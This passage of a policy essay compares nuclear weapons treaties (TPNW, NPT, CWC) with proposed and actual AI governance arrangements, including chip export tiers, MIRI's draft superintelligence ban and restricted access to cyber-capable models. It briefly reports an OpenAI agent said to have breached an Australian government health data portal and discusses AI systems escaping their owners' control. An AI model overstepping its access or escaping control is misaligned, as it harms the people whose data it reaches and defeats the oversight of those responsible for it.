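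The order in which states disarm is a bigger problem than how fast they do it. The CWC's percentages made the possessor states disarm at the same pace. Under the TPNW, each state has its own plan, and the treaty doesn't make that plan conditional on what its rivals do. If Pakistan joined alone, it would have to take its weapons off operational status at once while India kept its own ready. Rivals could agree to join on the same day, but they would have to negotiate that themselves.

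### What the treaty leaves open

The parties must designate a "competent international authority" to negotiate the destruction plans and verify them. In 2022 they decided that they did not have to choose one yet and gave the question to a working group led by Mexico and New Zealand. If a nuclear-armed state joins before they choose, the UN Secretary-General must call an extraordinary meeting. Verification was still on the list of areas to advance when the parties met in late 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam lays out three action priorities at first TPNW Review Conference*.

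Leaving this open is defensible, since a state with warheads would want a say in who inspects them, and an inspectorate with nothing to inspect would waste money. But it means the treaty has not solved the verification problem that delayed the chemical ban for years. Nobody has shown how inspectors could confirm that a state has declared every warhead.

For states that have never had the bomb, Article 3 requires them to keep whatever IAEA safeguards they already have and, at a minimum, to accept the standard agreement for non-nuclear-weapon states. It does not require the Additional Protocol. A former nuclear-armed state must accept more, because its safeguards must also give credible assurance that it has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The ban is therefore equal, but the inspection rules are not, and the heavier burden falls on the states that had the weapons, as it does under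 the CWC. (South Africa escapes it, because the rule covers only states that had nuclear weapons after 7 July 2017.)

### Stigma before disarmament

Beatrice Fihn led the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) when it won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize. She argued that countries could ban nuclear weapons without waiting for the states that have them, because governments have usually outlawed a weapon first and eliminated it afterwards. On this theory, a ban makes nuclear weapons disreputable. Banks then become reluctant to finance the companies that build them, voters in allied countries ask why their governments rely on them, and leaders get less prestige from owning them. Eventually, the disadvantages of keeping the weapons outweigh the benefits.

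The TPNW's members adopted much of this reasoning. In their 2022 declaration, they said they aimed to build a peremptory norm against nuclear weapons by "further stigmatizing and delegitimizing" them. A peremptory norm is a rule that binds every state regardless of consent, like the ban on slavery. In a 2018 joint statement, the five nuclear-weapon states had already said they would not accept any claim that the treaty contributes to customary law.

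The obvious objection is that earlier bans of this kind included major possessors, whereas the TPNW's members had no warheads to destroy. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain were founding parties to the biological ban, and the United States and Russia joined the chemical one. The landmine ban is a closer precedent for Fihn, because the United States, Russia and China stayed out. But Britain, France and Italy had large stocks when they joined it, and its members have destroyed more than 50 million mines.

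The history of chemical weapons partly supports Fihn. The Geneva Protocol condemned their use 72 years before the CWC took effect, and it too would have looked like a failure after five years. But the big powers kept gas for most of those 72 years despite the stigma, and gave it up once they had little military need for it. The precedent suggests that stigma can help make disarmament possible, but offers little evidence that stigma alone can cause it.

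Critics also point out that stigma works unevenly. Campaigners can lobby the British parliament or picket a French bank, but they cannot do the same in North Korea. If stigma worked only in democracies, it would leave the weapons with the governments least open to pressure. Supporters can answer that Russia and China also care about their reputation among African and Asian governments, many of which have joined the ban. That may be true, but neither country has slowed its nuclear programme out of concern for its reputation.

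### Whether it undermines the NPT

The first of several objections to the TPNW is that a government could make leaving the NPT look respectable by claiming that it was still bound by a ban on nuclear weapons. But the TPNW also prohibits building a bomb, and it takes longer to leave than the NPT. No state has made this switch, and the Arms Control Association notes that all of the TPNW's parties are also NPT members.

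The second criticism is that the TPNW, by requiring only the standard safeguards agreement, may have made it harder to establish the Additional Protocol as the norm for inspections. This is fair, since the treaty missed a chance to raise the standard. But it did not lower the standard, because the NPT does not require the protocol either and the TPNW forbids members to drop safeguards obligations they already have.

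Lawyers' third concern is Article 18, which says the TPNW does not affect obligations under existing agreements "where those obligations are consistent with the Treaty". If the two treaties ever conflicted, a government could argue that the newer one takes precedence. A real conflict is hard to find, because nothing in the NPT obliges a state to have or host nuclear weapons. An alliance commitment is more likely to conflict with the ban.

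Supporters reply that the ban carries out Article VI. The 2022 declaration calls it an "effective measure" towards nuclear disarmament, echoing the article's wording. They have a reasonable legal case, since Article VI binds every party to pursue negotiations on such measures, and these states negotiated and completed one. They can also say that the five nuclear-weapon states, which boycotted the talks, are in a poor position to criticise anyone else's good faith. But the ban fulfils at most its own members' share of the duty, because a treaty among states without warheads cannot end an arms race between other states.

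The political evidence does not show that the ban has done the NPT much damage. The NPT conferences of 2022 and 2026 failed over Ukraine and Iran, not over the ban. Do Hung Viet, who presided over the NPT conference in May 2026, spoke for Vietnam in support of the TPNW six months later. After the May conference failed, Seth Shelden of ICAN told Geo News that the nuclear-armed states and some of their allies were the ones "undermining the NPT". The ban may still have used up diplomatic time and goodwill, but it is hard to see what concession the five nuclear-weapon states would have made without it.

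### Who has joined

At the end of November 2026 the treaty had 75 parties and 26 further signatories, according to the UN report carried by allAfrica (2026). Together they make up just over half of the world's states. Growth has slowed to about two parties a year since June 2022, when Arms Control Association's *States-Parties Meet on Nuclear Arms Ban Treaty* counted 66 ratifications. At that rate the treaty would need more than fifty years to match the NPT's membership.

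Most of these states gave up little they had not already renounced. Of the 74 that had joined by March 2026, 64 are in regions with a nuclear-weapon-free zone. The EU members among the 74 are Austria, Ireland and Malta.

The TPNW removes the two-tier rule that many governments object to in the NPT, so their decisions on joining it help in judging those complaints. India, which condemned "nuclear apartheid", has not joined, which supports the view that it objected more to its own place in the two-tier system than to the system itself. Egypt and Iran voted for the text in 2017 but had not signed by March 2026. They may reasonably want Israel to move first. Brazil signed on the first day but had not ratified by March 2026, and may be protecting its submarine project.

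### Money, opinion and allies

The best evidence that the treaty has affected finance comes from campaigners. ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX counted 338 financial institutions with substantial investments in nuclear weapons companies in 2021 and 260 in early 2025, a fall of 23 per cent. Some of the investors who left cited the treaty, but others may have had commercial reasons. The weapons programmes have not lost funding, because taxpayers pay for them. ICAN estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent 72.6 billion dollars on these weapons in 2020 and about 100 billion in 2024.

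Public opinion favours the treaty in some allied countries. In a survey published in 2020, Gibbons, Herzog and Jonathon Baron found that about 75 per cent of Japanese respondents wanted Japan to join. The survey does not show that the treaty created this support, as Japanese opposition to nuclear weapons goes back to 1945. Despite this support, Japan has not joined.

Some NATO governments briefly showed interest in the treaty. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Norway sent observers to its first meeting in 2022. Three of them returned in 2023, but none did in March 2025. Italy had stayed away from every meeting, according to MeteoWeb's *La riunione del TPNW respinge le armi* (2025). Sweden voted for the treaty in 2017, decided against signing in 2019 and joined NATO in 2024. This shift back towards nuclear protection followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine. The ban did not cause it, but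 the stigma against nuclear weapons was too weak to prevent it.

### The first review conference

The parties held their first review conference in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026, with Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa presiding. More than 100 parties, signatories and observers took part, according to VietnamPlus' *Vietnam propone prioridades de acción para impulsar la prohibición de armas nucleares*. They aimed to agree on a five-year plan covering verification, wider membership, and help for people and places harmed by nuclear tests.

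South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, argued that rising tensions make disarmament more urgent and do not justify delay (*South Africa says global tensions 'no reason' to slow down nuclear disarmament*, Africanews, 2026). France and Russia had taken the opposite view at the NPT conference in May. Lamola is right that an arms race raises the danger, but the same tensions also make each nuclear-armed state less willing to disarm.

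On the morning of 4 December, ICAN was still announcing the live broadcast of the closing day and had not reported a final document. Earlier meetings had agreed on texts without much trouble. In March 2025, for example, the parties adopted a report, a declaration and several decisions, according to Reaching Critical Will's *TPNW Meeting of States Parties sets out the next phase of work*. The NPT's members have found agreement much harder, but they include nuclear-armed states.

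## AI agreements that would separate haves from have-nots

When governments negotiated the NPT and the 2017 nuclear ban, some states already had nuclear weapons. Several AI proposals would decide who may have the most powerful systems before anyone has built them. Some would sort states or companies into capability tiers, with higher tiers allowed a level of computing power, model access or AI development that others are not.

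No binding global treaty divides states into AI haves and have-nots. The Council of Europe's AI convention, which opened for signature in 2024 and admits countries outside Europe, gives its more technically advanced parties no extra rights. The divisions that exist today come from national export rules and company policies.

### Where the line could go

The simplest way to separate haves from have-nots is to list countries, but a list does not restrain a reckless company in a favoured country. A government could instead license companies, though foreign governments would then have to trust the licensing authority. An agreement could also limit what anyone may do, rather than name who may do it, by capping the chips an owner can hold or the computing that goes into a model, or by restricting access to the finished model.

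Developers train a model by running huge numbers of calculations, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), on specialised chips. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, prefer a limit on training computation because a regulator can apply it before a model exists, while tests of a model's abilities can miss dangers nobody thought to test for. They mention limits of $10^{25}$ FLOP for a training run and $10^{20}$ FLOP per second for a cluster of chips. Such a cluster would reach the training limit in $10^5$ seconds, or about 28 hours, so the hardware cap would do little without a way to monitor what the chips are doing.

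A limit on access works differently, because users never hold the technology. They send requests to a model on the developer's computers, through a connection the developer can monitor or cut off. This can share the benefits of AI widely, but it leaves users dependent on whoever runs the model.

### A club of AI powers

*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* (Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager, 2024) describes the proposal closest to the NPT, which it calls NPT+. A few major powers could develop AI capable of transforming economies or warfare, and would use export controls and other pressure to keep it from everyone else. They would also agree among themselves on norms for using it. Excluded states would get economic compensation, perhaps including access to finished models, and might also need security guarantees.

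The club's members would make most of the decisions. Some excluded states might not have to consent, since exporters don't need buyers' agreement to stop selling them chips. An excluded state would also have no obvious way to join, because the model depends on keeping membership small.

Inspection of the leading powers would be light by design, and they might disclose little more than their military doctrines. Emery-Xu and colleagues think this arrangement makes agreement easier, because powerful states like rules that protect their lead and dislike inspectors. Cheating would also matter less than under a ban that applied to everyone, since the tenth state to acquire a powerful weapon changes the balance of power much less than the first.

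The NPT+ proposal concedes that it could split the world into "haves" and "have-nots", and that this is probably unavoidable if only some nations may hold the technology. Compensation would help only if countries could enjoy the benefits of AI without having the dangerous parts. If a normal economy came to depend on the same chips that train the most advanced systems, exclusion would be very expensive.

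The safety benefit of NPT+ depends on how the danger changes as AI improves. If developers learn to make advanced systems reliably do what their makers intend, the club's members may have little reason to take further risks, and keeping others out could be enough. But if a riskier system always offers another advantage, NPT+ would only reduce the number of countries taking risks. Emery-Xu and colleagues don't claim to know which will happen, and they think it is too early to choose between this model, limits that apply to everyone and are checked by inspection, and a single international body with a monopoly.

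### Chips for states that accept safeguards

Other proposals would let countries join the club if they accepted its rules. Under one, Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits broadly and restrict supplies to states that stayed out. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works that draw on nuclear history, describes this proposal and warns that clubs of advanced states risk creating or deepening global divisions.

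*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) sets out a more detailed version, the Secure Chips Agreement, which borrows the NPT's link between exports and safeguards. A state could import large quantities of the most advanced AI chips only if a new International AI Agency found that it met agreed safety and security standards. A state that failed could try again later, so its status would depend on its conduct, whereas under the NPT status depends on a permanent cut-off date.

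The restriction would be narrow, since it would cover fewer than 1 in 400,000 chips. It could still be powerful, because AI chips go out of date within a few years and a country cannot rely on a stockpile for long. The supply chain runs mainly through the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, so only a small group of countries would have to enforce the agreement.

The permitted states would face scrutiny too. Their companies would report planned training runs, security measures and large data centres to their own governments, and the agency would check whether states and companies were keeping their commitments. At first the agency might only compare published documents with companies' promises. Belfield treats on-site inspection as a distant goal.

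All participants would follow the same standards but have unequal power. Belfield thinks the agency would more likely begin with American allies and without China. The main penalty would be a refusal to export chips, which hurts an importer much more than a country that helps make them. Later versions might build location checks and remote enforcement into the chips, so that others could restrict hardware a buyer owned. He also proposes that the United States and its allies train the most advanced models together in a joint public-private project. A country outside that project could meet every standard, buy the chips, and still be in a lower tier.

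He accepts that critics may call the agreement unfair and arrogant, as they do the NPT, and expects that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates might resent limits on their access. He replies that American export controls already restrict chips worldwide, and that under his plan excluded states would at least know how to get back in. This is a good argument for preferring his plan to the 2024 controls, but it does not show that the exporters should set the terms.

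### A ban on superintelligence for everyone

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants a much broader prohibition. Its researchers expect that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, would probably lead to human extinction if anyone built it with present methods. On that view, having a responsible state build it would make little difference, so letting a few states continue would leave most of the danger in place.

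Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, compare a worldwide halt with an American national project to gain unilateral control over AI development. The project would create a two-tier system with one state on top. They rate its risks of war, authoritarian rule and loss of control over AI as high. For a halt, they rate the risk of authoritarian rule as medium and the other two as low. These ratings are judgements, and a reader who thinks AI is easier to control would probably rate the project's risks lower.

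*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, shows what an equal ban might look like. No party could develop superintelligence, train a model with more than $10^{24}$ FLOP, or use more than $10^{23}$ FLOP to further train an existing one. Parties would have to report training runs between $10^{22}$ and $10^{24}$ FLOP in advance, and could proceed only if a new international agency did not object. They would also have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about 500,000 dollars in 2025, into facilities that the agency monitors.

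The two limits fit together fairly well. Sixteen H100s can perform about $1.58\times10^{16}$ operations per second, so even at full speed an unmonitored cluster of that size would need

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1.58\times10^{16}} \approx 6.3\times10^{7}\ \text{seconds} \approx 2\ \text{years}$$

to reach the ban. It could reach the reporting threshold in about a week, though, so the agency would depend partly on owners' honesty for smaller runs.

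American and Chinese data centres would face the same limits and inspectors as everyone else's, which would make the agreement much fairer than the NPT. Control over the agency would be less equal, because five of the 15 seats on its Executive Council would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. The other ten members would be elected for two-year terms.

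The five permanent members would have no veto, however. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the ten elected members could outvote the permanent ones if they voted together. The Council could also change the training limits without amending the treaty. If only the minimum of ten members attended, six votes would be enough to tighten them for every country. Formal amendments would be much harder, because any party could block one.

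MIRI's later version concentrates control further. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would make the United States and China the only initial members of the Executive Council, though the council could add others. The paper argues that these two countries matter most to any agreement and that a small council can adapt quickly. Both reasons are practical, but France and India would then be bound by the same prohibition as the United States and China and have far less control over it, because those two governments could change its limits.

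An equal ban could also preserve existing advantages. The limit would forbid new models even the size of DeepSeek's R1, a Chinese model released in 2025 that took roughly $4\times10^{24}$ FLOP to train. Countries and companies that already had larger models could generally keep using them, and the draft treaty would give other parties no right of access without the owner's agreement. India raised much the same objection to the nuclear test ban.

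Some of the draft's other rules favour strong states without naming them. Parties could normally trade AI chips with each other, but sales of chip-making equipment would need approval from the agency, which would first judge whether the buyer might divert the equipment or leave the treaty. Countries that already had chip factories would therefore keep their lead. A challenge inspection would go ahead only if a majority of the Council approved it, whereas under the CWC one goes ahead unless a large majority votes to stop it. A government with many allies on the Council would therefore be less likely to face an inspection.

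Enforcement is the most unequal part. As a last resort, any party would be allowed to sabotage or bomb facilities that it credibly believed were being used to develop superintelligence, including in countries that never joined. But few parties have the means to do this, and a country with nuclear weapons would be much more dangerous to attack than one without them. A state could leave after twelve months' notice, but would first have to surrender or disable its large chip clusters and manufacturing equipment.

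The limits would also need regular revision. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen threefold each year. At that rate it falls a hundredfold in a little over four years, and a run at the lower threshold of $10^{22}$ could then match one that takes $10^{24}$ today. They therefore want to restrict research into better methods as well. Without such restrictions, the Council would have to keep lowering the limits until they covered computers that ordinary businesses own.

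### The American chip tiers

The clearest real example of capability tiers was a rule the Biden administration published in its last days, in January 2025. It sorted countries into three groups for sales of advanced AI chips. The United States and 18 close partners, including Britain, Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could buy them with few limits. China, Russia, Iran and other countries under American arms embargoes were largely cut off. Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Poland and Switzerland, fell in between.

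A country in the middle group could generally import about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027. Its government could double that limit by signing an agreement with Washington on technology security. Companies that met American security standards could get a separate, larger allowance, and small orders did not count towards the national total. The rule also restricted exports of the most advanced closed models, so that a country could not avoid the chip limits by acquiring a finished system.

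The United States alone decided which countries belonged in each group. It offered countries in the middle group a way to get more chips, but gave them no vote on the conditions and no promise of promotion to the top group. It did not accept any outside inspection in return.

The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to comply with most of it. The Commerce Department said the rule would have stifled innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". It is unusual for the government at the top of a tier system to admit that the tiers would harm its relations with other countries. But the administration also wanted to sell more American chips, so concern about those relations was probably not its main reason.

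Washington then negotiated country by country, and some countries still had better access than others after the formal tiers ended. In November 2025 it approved sales of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to each of two companies, one Saudi and one Emirati. In January 2026 it began to consider, case by case, licences for sales to China of the H200, a powerful but older chip. A government with money or influence can gain better access faster under this system, but it has no published list of conditions to meet.

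### Who gets the strongest cyber models

Companies can create tiers of access too. OpenAI decided in September 2026 that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, the highest in its own risk framework. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get the full capabilities. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it plans to expand access and loosen the cyber safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

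The safety case for restricting access is fairly strong, because a tool that finds weaknesses in software can help attackers as well as defenders. But a hospital or government outside the group may have to defend itself without the best tools, even though attackers could eventually get something similar. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version with the cyber safeguards switched off, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). Few other governments have an institute that could ask for such access. An excluded state would have to ask an American company for access and persuade it to agree, since no treaty gives the state a right to appeal.

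### The US–China dialogue

After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The two governments' accounts, both quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), differ mainly in what they call the talks. Washington uses "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI, while Beijing uses "AI". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, but did not use it in the announcement.

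The arrangement neither permits nor forbids anything, so it does not create a capability tier, but it does give the US and Chinese governments a forum that others lack. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he also speaks of how "two nations" can reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership", which sounds a little like the start of an exclusive group.

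The talks were due to advance when Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, alongside a regional summit on 18 and 19 November. The day before the summit, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that the governments had not said publicly who would staff the incident channel or what would follow an alert.

Experts expect modest results. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo explains that both countries would first need to make their companies report serious incidents, and then agree on which ones to share. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. The United States is ahead, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept limits.

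The channel is also bilateral, but incidents can affect other countries. VOA reports that Australia said an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal there. Nothing in the September announcements commits Washington or Beijing to warn a third country in such a case.

| Arrangement | Who may do what | Who decides | What the excluded receive | Inspection of the permitted | Moving up |
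|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT+ (proposal) | A few powers develop the most advanced AI | The same powers | Compensation, perhaps access to models | Light | No obvious route |
| Secure Chips Agreement (proposal) | Compliant states import top chips | An agency, probably of American allies at first | A chance to qualify | Yes, mostly through reporting at first | Yes, by meeting the standards |
| MIRI's drafts (proposals) | Nobody develops superintelligence; members keep monitored chips | A 15-seat council, or at first only the United States and China | Non-members get no AI chips | Yes, for all members | Outsiders can join; the limits apply to all |
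| US chip rule, January 2025 (withdrawn) | 18 partners buy freely; most others up to a cap | The United States | Capped sales, or almost none | Security conditions for some buyers, none for the United States | Partly, by agreement with Washington |
| Full cyber access to GPT-6 Astra | A small group of testers | OpenAI | A version with stronger safeguards | OpenAI sets the terms | If OpenAI expands access |
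| US–China dialogue | No permissions or bans | The two governments | No announced role | None announced | No announced way to join |

### What other governments say

The European Union objected to the American chip rule on the day it appeared. The rule put only ten of the EU's 27 members in the top group, although all 27 share a single market. European commissioners Henna Virkkunen and Maroš Šefčovič said they were concerned about the restrictions on some members and that the EU should be able to buy American chips without limits. They did not ask Washington to abolish the tiers or to sell freely to everyone. Like India's complaint about the NPT, the EU's was at least partly about being put in the wrong class.

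In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, China argues more generally that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI, and opposes "exclusive groups" that hold others back. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies, and proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. This position serves China's interests, because American controls are aimed mainly at China. Its willingness to hold separate talks with Washington also suggests that it does not object to all small groups.

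India has emphasized access more than formal equality. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Prime Minister Narendra Modi argued that governance must include access for all, especially in the Global South, where computing power, skills, data and money are scarcest. African governments argued similarly at a summit in Kigali that April and called for a 60-billion-dollar fund for AI on the continent. Equal permission to train a large model does little for a country that lacks the data centres or electricity to do it. These governments would probably judge a tiered agreement largely by what it gave them, and an equal ban by whether it left them permanently behind.

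Many states also object to having no part in the decisions. A UN advisory body reported in September 2024 that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, belonged to none of the seven prominent international AI initiatives it examined, and that seven countries belonged to all of them. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state, and scheduled its first sessions for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

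A month later Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The UN dialogue has no such power. It covers only non-military uses and cannot change an American export licence or a company's decision about who may use its model.

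## What the weapons treaties imply for AI agreements

Critics of tiered AI agreements often cite the NPT as a warning. They argue that unequal rules harmed the NPT and that AI tiers would be unequal in the same way. If both claims are true, tiers would probably harm an AI agreement too.

### Testing the premises

Only a weak version of the first premise holds. The NPT kept most of its members despite its inequality. The best-supported harm is that Brazil and some other states refused new inspection duties, and even they complained mainly about the broken promise to disarm rather than the inequality itself. Judging by this record, states would join an unequal AI agreement and mostly obey it, but then refuse to strengthen it.

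That could still be fatal to an AI agreement. A rule written in 1968 against making nuclear weapons covers any bomb a state could build today, so the NPT could last for decades while its members accepted few new duties. A limit on training computation would go out of date within a few years if the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year. A single advance can also cut that requirement sharply. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced it about sevenfold by itself. If excluded states refused each tightening of the limits, as Brazil refused the Additional Protocol, the agreement could fail within a few years even if no state left it.

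The second premise is half right. A tiered AI agreement would be worse than the NPT in one respect, because the NPT denied most states a weapon but offered them reactors, while an AI agreement could deny them part of a technology their whole economy uses. But the NPT also used a cutoff date to fix each state's class permanently, and several AI proposals would let a state change class by meeting a standard.

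### The case against the nuclear comparison

Some critics reject the comparison with nuclear weapons for reasons unrelated to fairness. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, two American specialists in military technology, give three in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025). AI is useful almost everywhere, whereas nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy. AI also has no ingredient as easy to withhold as plutonium or enriched uranium. Its strategic value rises gradually as performance improves, while even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a state's position.

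Horowitz and Kahn describe the non-proliferation system as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody can get elsewhere. In AI, advanced chips come closest to meeting that condition, since one Taiwanese company dominates their manufacture and depends on machines from one Dutch company. But smugglers have reportedly taken large numbers of Nvidia's chips to China, Chinese firms have a strong incentive to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the need for chips. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that export controls can delay the spread of the technology but not prevent it. They would rather rely on existing regulators and on standards bodies like those for aviation and telecommunications.

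These are good objections to copying the NPT, but they concern whether exclusion would work and have little bearing on whether excluded states would resent it. They also make resentment matter more. A cartel that controls all the plutonium can tolerate its customers' resentment. But if a determined state can get powerful AI anyway, the agreement depends on that state's willingness to hold back, and unfair terms could make it less willing.

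Horowitz and Kahn consider superintelligence an ambiguous and unproven idea, but they also concede that it might give its creator a lasting advantage and so have the all-or-nothing value of a bomb. Their third objection is therefore weakest against proposals to ban superintelligence.

### What is different about AI

Klyman and Piliero (2024) point out in *AI and the A-bomb* that a country can run power reactors without making bomb-grade material, which gives inspectors something to look for. The distinction between civil and military use is less clear than they suggest, since Japan reprocesses spent fuel for civil use, but AI lacks even this imperfect distinction. Emery-Xu and colleagues describe a small drug company in North Carolina whose researchers used AI to search for toxic molecules and within hours had 40,000 candidates, including the nerve agent VX. A rule that kept such software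 from a country would also deprive it of a tool for finding medicines. The NPT could offer countries reactors in exchange for giving up bombs, but an AI agreement might have to offer the same model it forbids.

*The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) stresses that nuclear material leaves tiny traces inspectors can detect, while software does not. Once a developer has released a model openly, nobody can recall it, and users can train away its safety limits for little money. Copying partly reduces the inequality between states, because excluded states can often download a model a generation behind the best. But a state that keeps its promise falls behind one that copies. A mistake may also be permanent, because no government could delete every copy of a published model the way South Africa dismantled its six bombs.

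**Private developers.** Companies built 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. The five nuclear-weapon states own their arsenals and can bargain with them, whereas a government in the top AI tier would be making promises about systems that companies own. *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (McNamara, 2024) adds that the experts who design AI safeguards are closer to commercial interests than the government scientists of the nuclear age were. Rival states may not care much whether a company or a government owns a system. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research showing that Chinese military analysts treated Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power. The Outer Space Treaty is one precedent, since it makes each state answerable for what its companies do in space.

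**AI has no fixed set of possessors.** The NPT's drafters could set a cutoff of 1 January 1967 because nuclear tests are conspicuous and only five countries had carried one out. No comparable event marks a state as an AI power. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, puts American models only about seven months ahead of China's. Scher and colleagues expect that if those two countries stopped and nobody restrained the rest, the next developer would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

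*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that a restraint agreement could plausibly rest on the United States and China for now, with each bringing in its allies. Reaching one would get harder as AI development spread, because negotiators would have more governments to satisfy. A quick deal between two governments is easier to reach, but it leaves out countries that may soon be capable, as the NPT left out India. A slower deal could include them, but there may be more dangerous systems to control by then.

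### Why some researchers still use it

Hatz answers critics of the nuclear comparison by arguing that copying an institution such as the IAEA requires the two technologies to be closely similar, but learning from a past failure does not. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve the American lead. According to one of the works Hatz reviews, rivals will not regard an AI plan as fair if it locks in one nation's advantage. This lesson is about governments, so it applies despite the technical differences between AI and nuclear weapons.

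She also reports a more practical reply from a 2023 study of nuclear verification, which found that inspecting AI might become no harder than tasks nuclear inspectors have managed, if inspectors concentrate on chips and governments develop the methods in advance. Al Ramiah and colleagues go further and call the NPT and the CWC the strongest precedents for binding AI rules backed by inspections. McNamara sees more promise in a Cold War idea for reducing tension, in which one power takes a limited step and invites its rival to match it.

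Hatz's defence seems right, but it only justifies studying the NPT for warnings and does not show that an AI version would work. There is also only one NPT to study, so some apparent lessons may be accidents of its history.

### The value of what a ban would take away

Total bans have worked best on weapons that the strongest armies could do without. Emery-Xu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, finding no clear case in which major powers restricted a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Advanced AI in general has no such substitute. Armed forces want it for intelligence and logistics, and companies want it for nearly everything, so a general ban would deprive the leading states of income as well as power.

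Governments might give up much less by banning AI systems that nobody can control. American officials dismissed biological weapons in 1969 partly because they were hard to control. By the same reasoning, an AI system that escapes its owner's control has little military use, however capable it is. But governments would have to agree that the banned systems really are uncontrollable.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on that belief. Suppose a government values a superintelligence it can control at $V$, expects to lose $L$ if the system escapes, and thinks it would keep control with probability $p$. Building the system looks worthwhile if

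$$pV > (1-p)L, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{L}{V+L}.$$

If the loss from failure would be nine times the gain from success, building the machine is worthwhile only if the probability of success, $p$, exceeds 0.9. A government that estimates $p$ at 80 per cent therefore gives up nothing by accepting a ban, while one that faces the same stakes but estimates $p$ at 95 per cent would give up a large expected gain.

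Experts do not agree on $p$ either. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents gave at least a one-in-ten chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. That figure is alarming, but most respondents put the chance lower. Scher and colleagues accept that in mid-2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt.

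A pessimistic government would also gain little by stopping alone, the way the United States gave up germ weapons, because an escaped superintelligence would harm even the countries that had refused to build one. It needs optimistic governments to stop too, and inspectors to confirm that they have.

Even a narrow ban would prohibit some useful systems. Nobody knows how much training produces dangerous abilities, so a cautious limit has to be set well below the amount likely to be dangerous. MIRI's proposal would let people keep using today's AI but would prevent many of the improvements they could otherwise expect.

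### Whether a small state would join

The United States and China would decide mainly on what a ban cost them. A smaller state also has to ask whether anyone will deliver what it was promised. Suppose, with invented numbers, that joining a two-tier agreement means giving up AI development worth 3 to such a state. Of this, 2 is the value of keeping pace with its rivals, which may go on developing AI. In return the state gets a promise of benefits worth 4, perhaps cheap access to models, which arrive with probability $d$. It joins if

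$$4d > 3, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad d > 0.75.$$

Under a total ban, the state's rivals stop as well, so it no longer loses the 2 and gives up only 1. It joins if $4d > 1$, or $d > 0.25$. If the promise had an even chance of being kept ($d = 0.5$), the state would join the equal agreement but not the unequal one.

Equal rules reduce what a state gives up by joining, but the ban may also shrink the benefits, because nobody would be building the systems that were going to supply them. If the benefits fall from 4 to 1, the state joins only if $d$ exceeds 1, which is impossible. Even if delivery were certain, the state would gain nothing by joining.

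Changing one assumption at a time gives different answers.

| Change | Condition for joining | Required $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| Total ban with benefits of 4, but the state expects its rivals to cheat half the time | $4d > 1 + 0.5\times2$ | Above 0.5 |
| Two tiers, but the state has no rivals in AI | $4d > 1$ | Above 0.25 |
| Two tiers, with half the benefits delivered on joining | $2 + 2d > 3$ | Above 0.5 |
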